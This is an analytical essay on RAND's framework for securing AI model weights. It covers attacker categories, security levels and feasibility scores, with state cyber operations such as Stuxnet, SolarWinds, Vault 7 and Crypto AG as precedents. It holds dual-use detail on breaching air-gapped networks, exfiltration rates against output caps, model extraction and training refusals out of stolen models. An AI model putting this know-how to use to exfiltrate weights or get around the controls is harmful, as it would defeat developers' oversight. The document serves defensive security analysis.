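# Past state cyber operations as precedents for securing AI model weights

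## How RAND's security levels use past cyber operations

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. They are stored in ordinary computer files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines, where its developer cannot monitor it. AI companies and governments have begun to ask how much protection the weights need, and against whom. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, so much of the evidence comes from older cases of espionage, sabotage and crime in which someone got into a system its owners were trying to protect.

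*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and illustrates them with hundreds of real intrusions. It also divides attacking operations into five classes by their resources and defines five levels of protection to match.

RAND (2024) focuses on weights, rather than source code or training data, largely because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model. Running it also requires the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is a small piece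 of information which many employees know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a podcast interview in which Nevo, the report's lead author, tells Rodriguez that a developer loses control over how a model is used once its weights are stolen. A developer can monitor what customers do with a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the model privately and train the refusals away. This worries Nevo more than lost commercial advantage, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

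By mid-2024, Nevo and colleagues could point to two leaks of capable models, but neither revealed much about defence. Meta was giving its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked when somebody posted it online in 2023. The French company Mistral had distributed a model quite freely to clients, and a client's employee put it online in 2024. They had to look at thefts of other things to find out what a determined state can do against a company that is trying hard to keep a secret.

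### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND calls its classes of attacking operation operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Head start | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
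| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | The attacker's own hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
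| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of OC5 |

The categories describe operations rather than actors, so the same state can run operations in more than one category. A leading cyber power runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. Each category includes the capabilities of the weaker ones, so an OC4 operation can also use an insider. Insiders share a category with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same and many of the defences overlap.

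RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. For each level, RAND gives a benchmark listing the minimum measures it estimates a system needs, but it did not intend these lists as a formal standard. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could reach SL5.

Later work still uses RAND's terms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of the top level from RAND. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the scheme to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five levels matched to the same kinds of attacker. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo has called for a national effort to reach SL5.

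### Where past operations enter

RAND defined the five categories first, in consultation with experts, rather than deriving them from the costs of past operations. Its report does not tie OC3's ten people or OC4's $10 million to any operation whose staff and budget had been reconstructed, and it does not sort its cases by category.

Some historical examples fit the definitions closely. Nevo and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which fits "more than 100 times per year". They also recount that IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it, and outside researchers found it only in the late 1980s. This fits the idea of an attacker years ahead of public knowledge. These examples illustrate the definitions, but the headcounts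 and budgets are still based on expert judgement.

RAND used past operations in the next step, when it decided which attack vectors to list. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use. For attacks so new that hardly any cases existed, mostly attacks on AI systems themselves, it was enough that most of the experts who commented thought them likely. For a small number of advanced methods, RAND required several experts to testify that real uses existed, although the evidence was not public. Where direct evidence was missing, RAND sometimes offered an analogous case instead.

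RAND also used past cases when setting its feasibility scores, which rate how likely each category of attacker is to succeed with each attack vector. It collected estimates from experts, showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops for them to debate their views. Each published score is a rough "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. RAND discarded claims that contradicted the record of past operations, such as a claim that an attack is infeasible for a category when several attackers in that category have carried it out.

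This check is useful almost entirely for catching scores that are too low, because a successful attack proves that the attack is possible. A lack of known attacks doesn't prove that an attack is hard, so the cases can't show that any score is too high. The cases also couldn't have supplied the scores by themselves, because the report includes only successful attacks. Estimating a success rate would require data on failures, which attackers have no reason to publish and defenders may never notice.

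RAND's framework is only partly calibrated on real operations. Those operations largely determined which attack vectors it lists and were the basis for raising some scores that had been too low, but experts supplied the rest.

The cases are also a mixed lot. Appendix A of the report groups them by attack vector, not by who was responsible, and sorting them the other way gives roughly this:

- State operations. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products. A group based in China took tens of millions of personnel records from the US government. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign belong here too.
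- Crimes. Men posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The makers of the SamSam ransomware reportedly earned $5.9 million by attacking machines whose owners had not installed old updates.
- Accidents. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.
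- Laboratory demonstrations. Researchers have worked out passwords from the sound of typing, as picked up by a nearby phone. Others recovered one component of several OpenAI models by querying them as ordinary customers.

A few entries fit none of these, such as the suspicion that a Russian cryptographic standard has a hidden weakness. Another is a USB cable with a concealed remote-control chip, which sells for $180. Nevo told Rodriguez that he had seen no report of anyone using such a cable in an attack.

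These cases support different conclusions. Accidents show that careful organisations make mistakes, whether or not an attacker is there to exploit them. Demonstrations show that an attack is technically possible, though usually under conditions that the researchers chose. Only the state operations are direct evidence of what an OC4 or OC5 attacker will do against a real target when it risks getting caught.

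### What a feasibility score means

Each score from 1 to 5 represents a range for the probability that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The probability accounts for whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk.

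RAND's scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protection, roughly SL1. If a vector is specifically meant to beat a special defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the victim has that defence. A score of 5 for an OC4 operation therefore does not predict how the operation would fare against a company that had reached SL4. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. Breaking into a random office computer that leads nowhere does not count. The whole theft can be much less likely to succeed than any single step. If it needs three independent steps and each has an even chance, it succeeds one time in eight.

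*Securing AI Model Weights* defines its scores in two conflicting ways. In the note to the table, a score describes an arbitrary actor from the category, but in the longer explanation it describes the actor in the category who is best at that particular attack. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes ransomware gangs, terrorists and disgruntled researchers. The second definition seems more likely to be the intended one, since it is hard to picture an arbitrary member of such a varied group.

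RAND's rule is to introduce defences against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching category scores above 1. Armed break-in, for example, scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 for OC1 to OC5, so defences aimed at it start at SL4. The SL4 benchmark includes heavier guarding than SL3, and SL5 adds more. The rule was only a guide, though. Guards at the data centre appear as early as SL1 because they are useful against much more than armed raids, and RAND repeatedly adjusted the lists after talking to experts.

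The only precedent given for this row fits its scores poorly. In a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. Nothing in the account points to a state, yet all three non-state categories score 1, which implies that such attacks are a matter for states. The scores could still be right. One poorly secured facility does not make the average attempt likely to succeed, and thieves who want hardware to resell, unlike those who want model weights, do not need to find the right machine or decrypt what is on it.

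The cut-off also allows more risk than it appears to, because a score of 1 can mean a chance of success as high as 20 percent. If five independent attempts each have a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). RAND acknowledges that many attempts add up in this way, but its rule applies to one operation at a time. A company that follows it could therefore leave out a defence against an attack that at least one gang would probably carry out successfully.

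Five attempts with a 20 percent chance each have a 67 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. But if the 20 percent means that one company in five can always be breached and the others never can, five attempts on the same company still have only a 20 percent chance between them. Five attempts on five different companies would have the full 67 percent chance. Attempts on different companies are the greater worry when several developers hold models of similar ability, because a thief who wants such a model does not much care whose it is.

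### Operations that nobody has discovered

A list of known attacks includes only those that were discovered and made public. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the RAND report, Nevo and colleagues write that a purely empirical analysis of detected operations "would systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent the advanced methods are.

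One of their own examples shows how this happens. Itkin and Cohen (2021), researchers at the security company Check Point, studied a tool in *The Story of Jian* that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had used to exploit a zero-day in Windows. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about and so has not patched. The tool gave an intruder who was already on a machine full control over it. Itkin and Cohen found that it was a copy of a tool code-named EpMe, which belonged to the Equation Group, security researchers' name for what they believe is a hacking unit of the NSA.

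EpMe dates from 2013 at the latest. The core of the Chinese copy has a compilation date of October 2014, and APT31 used the copy from at least 2015. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of Equation Group tools that included EpMe, which later allowed Itkin and Cohen to compare the two versions. How APT31 obtained the American files is unknown. Check Point's *Jian*, a shorter account of the same research, offers three guesses: APT31 captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that both sides had entered, or took them by attacking the Equation Group's own infrastructure.

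A list of known attacks compiled at the start of 2016 would have included neither tool, although two states' hackers had working versions. No one published the link between the tools until 2021. The case supports RAND's warning, but the report slightly overstates how early Chinese hackers had the flaw. Nevo and colleagues write that they acquired and used it at least four years before its discovery, but that is the age of the American original. The evidence for Chinese use goes back about two years before the patch, or two and a half counting from the compilation date.

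The case is also weaker evidence than its place in RAND's appendix suggests. RAND lists it under "direct access to zero-days at scale", which concerns attackers who have 50 unknown flaws instead of two, enough to break through several layers of defence in a row. The case involves only one copied exploit, though Itkin and Cohen mention another Chinese group that had reused an American exploit, probably after picking it up from network traffic. RAND's better evidence for scale is a Chinese law that requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state.

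Because the public record is incomplete, it is reasonable to accept expert testimony about secret cases, but outsiders cannot check it. They cannot tell whether two experts had the same operation in mind, or how closely those operations resembled an attack on a company.

### Agreement about weak attackers, disagreement about strong ones

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people according to their methods chapter, or 31 according to their conclusion. Six were government national security staff and 14 worked at leading AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The interviewees largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but split on OC4 and OC5. They agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical intrusion, supply chains or recruited spies. They especially disagreed about zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's sound, power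 use or radio emissions.

Nevo explained to Rodriguez that there is less evidence about more capable attackers. Defenders see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks a year, so they know what those attackers can do. They have fewer cases involving criminal syndicates, and there is "huge uncertainty" about the most capable attackers. Some experts told the team that standard industry practice would stop even the best state operations, while others said that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thinks the known breaches are enough to rule out the first view. He thinks the second "slightly" overstates the case, because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. The public record leaves most of the range between these views open.

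The uncertainty falls on the part of the framework that separates states from everybody else. Nevo and colleagues twice count eight attack vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. In their summary figure the number is "about a dozen". Going by the scores in their table, it is nine:

- intentional backdoors in security products
- model extraction, or working out the weights from a model's answers
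- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement, in which a spy applies for a job at the target
- leverage over the organisation, for instance through investment

The figure of eight may come from leaving out military takeover, the only one of the nine on which OC4 also scores 1.

The appendix cites at least one real state operation for four of these attack methods. Its example of a backdoor is Crypto AG, and its example of a side-channel attack is the CIA listening to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. For human agents, it cites those the Soviet Union had in sensitive posts in Britain and Israel, and for military seizure, the soldiers who forced their way into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. For organisational leverage,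 it cites an accusation by the US Department of Justice against the Chinese company Huawei. Its examples of evading access controls involve security researchers, a hotel burglar and activists who got into a company's surveillance cameras, and its example of an armed break-in is the Chicago robbery. For model extraction and the penetration of secure hardware, the appendix describes techniques and research results but no state operation.

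## Stuxnet and other breaches of isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet or to any other network. RAND's top security level requires most copies of the weights to be kept on such a network. States have nonetheless been breaching isolated networks for about two decades. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. RAND cites it as an example of the use of zero-days, physical access to a sensitive system, and attacks through suppliers.

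### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Small Siemens industrial computers controlled the machinery, and engineers programmed them from Windows computers with no outside connection. Anyone who wanted to change the programming from abroad needed somebody to carry code into the building. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had done this together. Neither government has officially admitted it.

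The security company Symantec traced the operation to November 2005, when the attackers registered the first servers for controlling Stuxnet. In November 2007, somebody uploaded a version of the program to a public virus-scanning service. This version closed valves so that pressure would build inside the centrifuges. It had little ability to spread by itself, so it needed a carrier.

Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer to help get Stuxnet into the plant. Two front companies tried to get him inside, and the second succeeded in 2007, when he went in as a mechanic. He noted how the systems were set up, and later either plugged a USB stick into the control system or infected an engineer's device. In 2024 Modderkolk reported in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that a Dutch engineer had instead brought the code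 in with water pumps. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed intelligence sources. In both, someone with a legitimate reason to be in the plant took the code in, but who it was remains unsettled.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a version that spread by itself, perhaps because they no longer had anyone who could enter Natanz. From June it infected five Iranian companies, later identified by the security company Kaspersky, that worked on industrial control systems and whose staff could carry the program to Natanz without knowing it. By 2010 it used at least four zero-days, one of which ran the program as soon as somebody opened an infected USB stick's folder in Windows. RAND describes the attacks on the five suppliers as prerequisites for the operation and mentions them in the same sentence as the mechanic, but the published histories suggest that the mechanic and the suppliers delivered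 different versions of the program, about two years apart.

The later version changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from the plant's operators. It raised the frequency that drove them from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz and, weeks later, dropped it to 2 hertz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The institute inferred this from what international inspectors saw, and centrifuges of that type often broke even without sabotage. Analysts still disagree about how much the sabotage delayed the nuclear programme.

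VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. Stuxnet spread by itself, which got it into the Natanz plant a second time but also carried it far beyond the plant and led to its discovery. Within months of the discovery, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers.

### Was it an OC5 operation?

Stuxnet is the obvious candidate for OC5, with its 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion, but the published estimates support the match unevenly.

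The length of the Stuxnet operation is its best-established detail. Nearly five years passed between the first server registrations and the worm's discovery, and the dates come from technical records rather than people's memories.

Estimates of Stuxnet's staff cover only the programmers. Symantec guessed in 2011 that the version it had analyzed took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky estimated ten people working for two or three years. Both are informed guesses from reading the code, and they leave out the spies, the people who ran the front companies and the engineers who knew how to break a centrifuge. A team of ten programmers would be no bigger than the criminal gangs in OC3, but there is no reliable public count of everyone else who worked on the operation.

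Stuxnet's cost is its least certain detail. *De Volkskrant* reported in 2024 that development had cost more than a billion dollars, but outsiders can't check the figure or tell what it includes. That makes it hard to compare with RAND's budgets, which cover a specific operation and count the attacker's existing infrastructure separately. RAND notes that a state that has already built its tools can mount another attack for much less than it spent developing them. Stuxnet shared code with other spying programs, so some of the spending may have served several operations.

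Stuxnet's duration and mix of skills therefore fit OC5 well, but the operation provides almost no evidence for OC5's figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion.

### Getting in and out on a USB stick

Other cases show that attackers can breach isolated networks with much less effort. In 2008 a program called Agent.btz got into both classified and unclassified US military networks. The NSA noticed the program trying to contact its controllers from inside a classified network, and the clean-up reportedly took about 14 months. According to RAND, the incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

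How Agent.btz got into US military networks is less clear than RAND suggests. In RAND's account, it came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 only that someone had put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the region. Former officials later told the *Washington Post* that somebody had probably picked up the program at a public computer. If they were right, the attackers may not have targeted the base. The Pentagon has not said publicly what information, if any, left its networks.

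Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attacker first infects an engineer's internet-connected computer, and the malware copies itself onto the next USB stick the engineer plugs in. When the stick goes into a computer on the isolated network, the malware copies itself there and collects the data the attacker wants. A later stick carries the data back out. Nevo thinks isolation is still well worth having, since such malware is hard to write and the attacker can communicate with it only occasionally.

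In 2021, the security company ESET surveyed malware built to breach isolated networks and found 17 families of tools from the previous 15 years, including Stuxnet. Researchers suspected that states were behind all of them, and many ran for years before anyone noticed. According to RAND's summary, almost half used a software flaw to run automatically when someone inserted a USB stick, and almost half could carry commands in as well as data out.

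In October 2024 ESET described two more sets of tools, which a group called GoldenJackal had used against isolated systems, one at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and the other at a European government organisation. ESET did not tie the group to a particular state. Seventeen malware families in 15 years is only about one a year, but isolated networks are rare, and outside researchers seldom get to examine them.

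### What RAND concludes about isolation

RAND gives an OC5 operation a score of 4 for getting into an isolated network, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. These cases make that score believable. They offer less support for the OC3 score, which must also be above 1 because RAND does not score this attack as feasible only for states. The known malware all looks like the work of states or of groups with similar skills. However, OC3 also includes insiders, and an insider who works on the isolated network already has access to it.

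Isolated networks also leak by accident. Many of the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests to check whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. An attacker can wait for such an event or try to cause one, for instance by disrupting an important service so that engineers rush to connect outside equipment to repair it. The SL5 benchmark therefore forbids connecting outside devices to an isolated network even when the system is down.

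RAND still asks for more isolation at each level, and it limits how much data can leave. The last column of this table shows what those limits would mean for a model with two terabytes of weights.

| Level | Isolation | Limit on data leaving | Allowance for a 2-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | One option for researchers is a secure environment where they can run any code on the weights | For example, 1 percent of the weights' size a year | 20 gigabytes a year |
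| SL4 | Physically separate setups with a few controlled connections | For example, 5 percent a year across all connections, enforced in hardware | 100 gigabytes a year |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use | 50 gigabytes a month in any form, with several people approving each transfer | 600 gigabytes a year |

Oddly, the allowance is largest at SL5, where 50 gigabytes a month is more than 5 percent of the weights a year for any model smaller than 12 terabytes. RAND would presumably answer that the two limits cover different things. The SL4 limit applies to a connection that runs day and night, while data leaves an SL5 network rarely, on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. SL5 also keeps all the SL4 measures. SL5's security then depends much more on the people who approve the transfers than on the 50-gigabyte cap.

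### Taking out terabytes

Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, and the sabotage did not depend on getting any data back out. Someone stealing model weights can send in a program just as small but has to bring out two terabytes, about four million times as much. Copying that takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 185 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice. At SL4's limit of 5 percent of the weights a year, or roughly 25 kilobits a second, a full copy would take 20 years.

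RAND also lists laboratory methods for getting data across an air gap without a USB stick, such as making a computer's memory emit Wi-Fi signals. Mordechai Guri, the researcher who demonstrated the Wi-Fi method, reached about 100 bits a second. At that speed, two terabytes would take about 5,000 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. That key would be enough to unlock encrypted weights that the thief had obtained some other way.

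A thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, which would shrink a model that uses 16 bits per weight to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of specialised parts, only some of which run at a time, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the smaller copy is 125 gigabytes. Stealing that much would take 15 months at SL4's rate, or two and a half months under SL5's cap of 50 gigabytes a month if nobody questioned the transfers. RAND advises companies setting such limits to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, but its own 50-gigabyte cap is fixed and does not adjust for this.

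The Vault 7 leak shows that large amounts of data can also leave an isolated network without using a network connection. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, took documents about the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022. RAND cites the leak as an example of a severe breach and as evidence of how many zero-days the CIA had, but the way the files left is at least as relevant to securing model weights.

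A CIA task force concluded in October 2017 that the employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the system did not monitor what its users did. The lower figure is less than a tenth of a two-terabyte model, but more than the 125 gigabytes a thief might settle for. The upper figure equals 17 full copies, but it is the most he could have taken, so the case does not prove that he stole terabytes of data.

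The CIA's network was also poorly protected on the inside. The task force found that users shared administrator passwords and that removable media had no effective controls. It added that the agency might never have learned of the loss if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks. A company at SL3 would already block unapproved USB devices and stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Vault 7 is therefore a good precedent for a company that isolates its network and then trusts everyone inside, but a weaker one for a company that follows the rest of RAND's list.

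### The dispute over output limits

In RAND's interviews, experts argued heatedly about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some thought this was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

The disagreement may come partly from people having different uses in mind. A researcher who needs a few charts and test scores can work within a tight limit, but a public chatbot cannot. If a token is about four bytes of text, 25 kilobits a second is roughly 800 tokens a second, enough to write about 150 answers at once at a typical reading pace. RAND's wording seems to apply the limit to each protected setup, so a company could serve more customers by running more copies. But a thief who could draw on 20 setups at once would then need one year instead of 20.

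The limits also protect only large things. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some research know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Models that serve customers

A model that answers questions from the public needs outside connections, so it can't be completely isolated. For SL5, RAND proposes keeping production copies inside a tamper-resistant device. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, which hold secret keys and use them without releasing them. RAND's device would hold a whole model and let customers query or fine-tune it, with no way to output the weights.

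Such a device is much harder to build than one for a key, because a key is tiny, while a large model needs many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked developing such a device eighth among the field's most important tasks. The exception for production use therefore depends on equipment that someone still has to develop.

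The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, avoids the problem by allowing no publicly accessible components on the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect the value of its best models to come increasingly from that internal research rather than from customers.

Inside the protected network, the weights sit in even more isolated Weight Enclaves. Only approved and cryptographically signed code can run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft gives no figure for this limit, which companies would set based on the size of the model and the threat they face. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's written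 reasoning from its answers, or having the model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models then carry out.

Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites could become impractical, because the sites would have to exchange updates by courier, perhaps once a day. This requirement also brings back the regular movement of storage devices that Stuxnet and the tools in ESET's survey exploited, although the draft requires companies to screen all incoming data before it reaches internal systems.

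The wider protected network can include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that such links can withstand an attack by a state. Their design could protect a model that a company uses only for its own research. If the company also sells access to that model, the copies that serve customers are outside the protected network, and a thief could try to steal those instead.

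## Attacks on technology companies and through their products

A model that serves customers runs on networked computers, in a company that depends on other firms' software, cloud services and equipment. States have broken into such companies for years, sometimes to steal from them and sometimes to reach their customers. A supply chain attack reaches its target through a product or service the target relies on. Stuxnet's makers infected five engineering companies to reach one plant. The SolarWinds attackers used one product to install a backdoor at thousands of organisations, then used it to enter a small share of them.

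### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion helps large organisations monitor and manage their networks. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), intruders got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The intruders placed a small program on the server that built Orion from its source code. When the server built a new version, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate, so customers' computers found a genuine signature when they checked it. The company began sending out the tampered updates in March 2020, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them.

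The hidden code did nothing for about two weeks on a customer's machine. Then it sent the name of the machine's network to the attackers' servers, so that they could choose which victims to pursue. Nevo told Rodriguez that the attackers went on to install more malware at over 200 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, several US government departments, NATO and the European Parliament. Unlike Stuxnet, this malware did not spread by itself. The attackers controlled each intrusion by hand, which was slow but gave defenders much less to notice.

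The US government's count was lower. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported for the Associated Press that the attackers had complete access to files and email at no fewer than nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. The figure came from Anne Neuberger, then the top White House cybersecurity official. She gave it "as of today", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and Bing (2021) reported for Reuters that the investigation would take several more months.

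Nevo's total also includes foreign bodies such as NATO, which Neuberger's two groups leave out. SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the attackers had used the update to hack fewer than 100 customers, but some victims of the same campaign had never installed Orion. GAO found that some agencies had kept too few records to investigate properly, so an exact count may be impossible. On any of these figures, the attackers pursued about 1 percent or less of the organisations they could have entered.

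At some victim organisations, the attackers moved from the office network to the cloud. When an employee logs in to a service such as Microsoft 365, a server at their organisation can confirm their identity with a digitally signed token. The attackers stole the key used to sign these tokens. They could then forge tokens to log in as any employee without a password or a second login step, and changing the passwords did not lock them out.

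Nevo puts the attackers' undetected access to the victims at about 14 months, which seems too long for SolarWinds' customers. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, nine months after the first tampered update, when it noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for an employee's login. The 14-month figure is about right if counted from October 2019, when the attackers were testing harmless changes to Orion. They may have gone unnoticed inside SolarWinds for nearly two years.

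### Which category SolarWinds fits

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2021 that "certainly more than 1,000" engineers had probably worked on the attack. That matches the headcount in RAND's definition of OC5, though nobody has published a budget for the attack. Smith did not explain how Microsoft estimated the number from the traces it saw, and a company that has just suffered a breach has some interest in making the attackers sound formidable.

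The SolarWinds attackers were unusually patient and careful, and their nearly two years of work fit OC5 reasonably well. Their methods fit less well, because OC5 attackers are supposed to be years ahead of public knowledge, and these attackers used ideas that defenders could have read about. The security company CyberArk had described the token forgery in 2017. In the same year, another group hid malware in an official version of the clean-up program CCleaner, which more than two million people installed, and then picked out a few dozen computers at technology companies.

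It is also unclear whether SolarWinds should count as one operation or many. The tampering with Orion served against every victim at once, so the work would not have been divided by victim. As a rough comparison, dividing 1,000 engineers evenly among Neuberger's 109 victims gives about nine each, slightly fewer than the ten people in OC3. An AI company caught up in such a campaign would face tools built by a very large team but, at first, only a few people using them. SolarWinds as a whole probably belongs between OC4 and OC5, and the effort against a typical victim was closer to OC4 or below.

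### Crypto AG

American and German intelligence exploited a supplier's products for decades, much longer than the year or more that the SolarWinds attackers spent getting into position. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products so that they could read messages that customer governments thought were secure. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement, called Operation Rubicon, in 2020, using internal histories from both agencies.

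Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries over the years, so its secret owners did not need to predict which countries would matter. Iran was already using the machines when it took American hostages in 1979, as was Argentina when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. RAND's definition of OC5 includes this kind of access, which a state has built up over decades.

Budgets are a poor measure of this advantage. The agencies reportedly paid about $5.75 million for the company and then shared its profits, so reading one more customer's messages cost them very little. The purchase price was far below OC5's $1 billion budget, yet no criminal gang could have done the same.

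RAND cites Crypto AG under two attack vectors. Attacks through products and services score 5 for OC5, while intentional backdoors in security products score only 2, or a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. The gap makes some sense, because an attacker who can use any product has thousands to choose from, while Crypto AG's owners needed customers to trust one kind of product from one company. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. RAND's 2026 report no longer lists intentional backdoors separately and mentions Crypto AG only among attacks through products and services.

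The Crypto AG case differs from the theft of weights in how the attacker gets the encrypted data. Crypto AG's customers sent their messages by radio or cable, where American intelligence could intercept them, so a weak cipher was enough to let it read them. Weights mostly stay on servers, so a hidden flaw in the software that encrypts them would only help a thief who could also copy the encrypted files.

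### Operation Aurora and the stolen Microsoft key

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, which the security company McAfee named Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. At Google it reportedly began with an instant message to an employee in China, with a link to a web page that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft had known about the flaw since September 2009 but had not yet released a patch, though most accounts call it a zero-day. The attackers used the employee's computer to reach software developers at Google's headquarters and the system that stored their code.

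McAfee found that several of the victims had barely protected these systems. Anyone who controlled a developer's computer could often copy and change the source code. McAfee saw no evidence that the attackers had changed anything, though a company could only be sure by comparing its code with old backups. Changing the code could have let them attack the victims' customers, as the SolarWinds attackers did ten years later. RAND lists Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The description of heavy investment probably fits Google's security in general better than the code systems McAfee examined.

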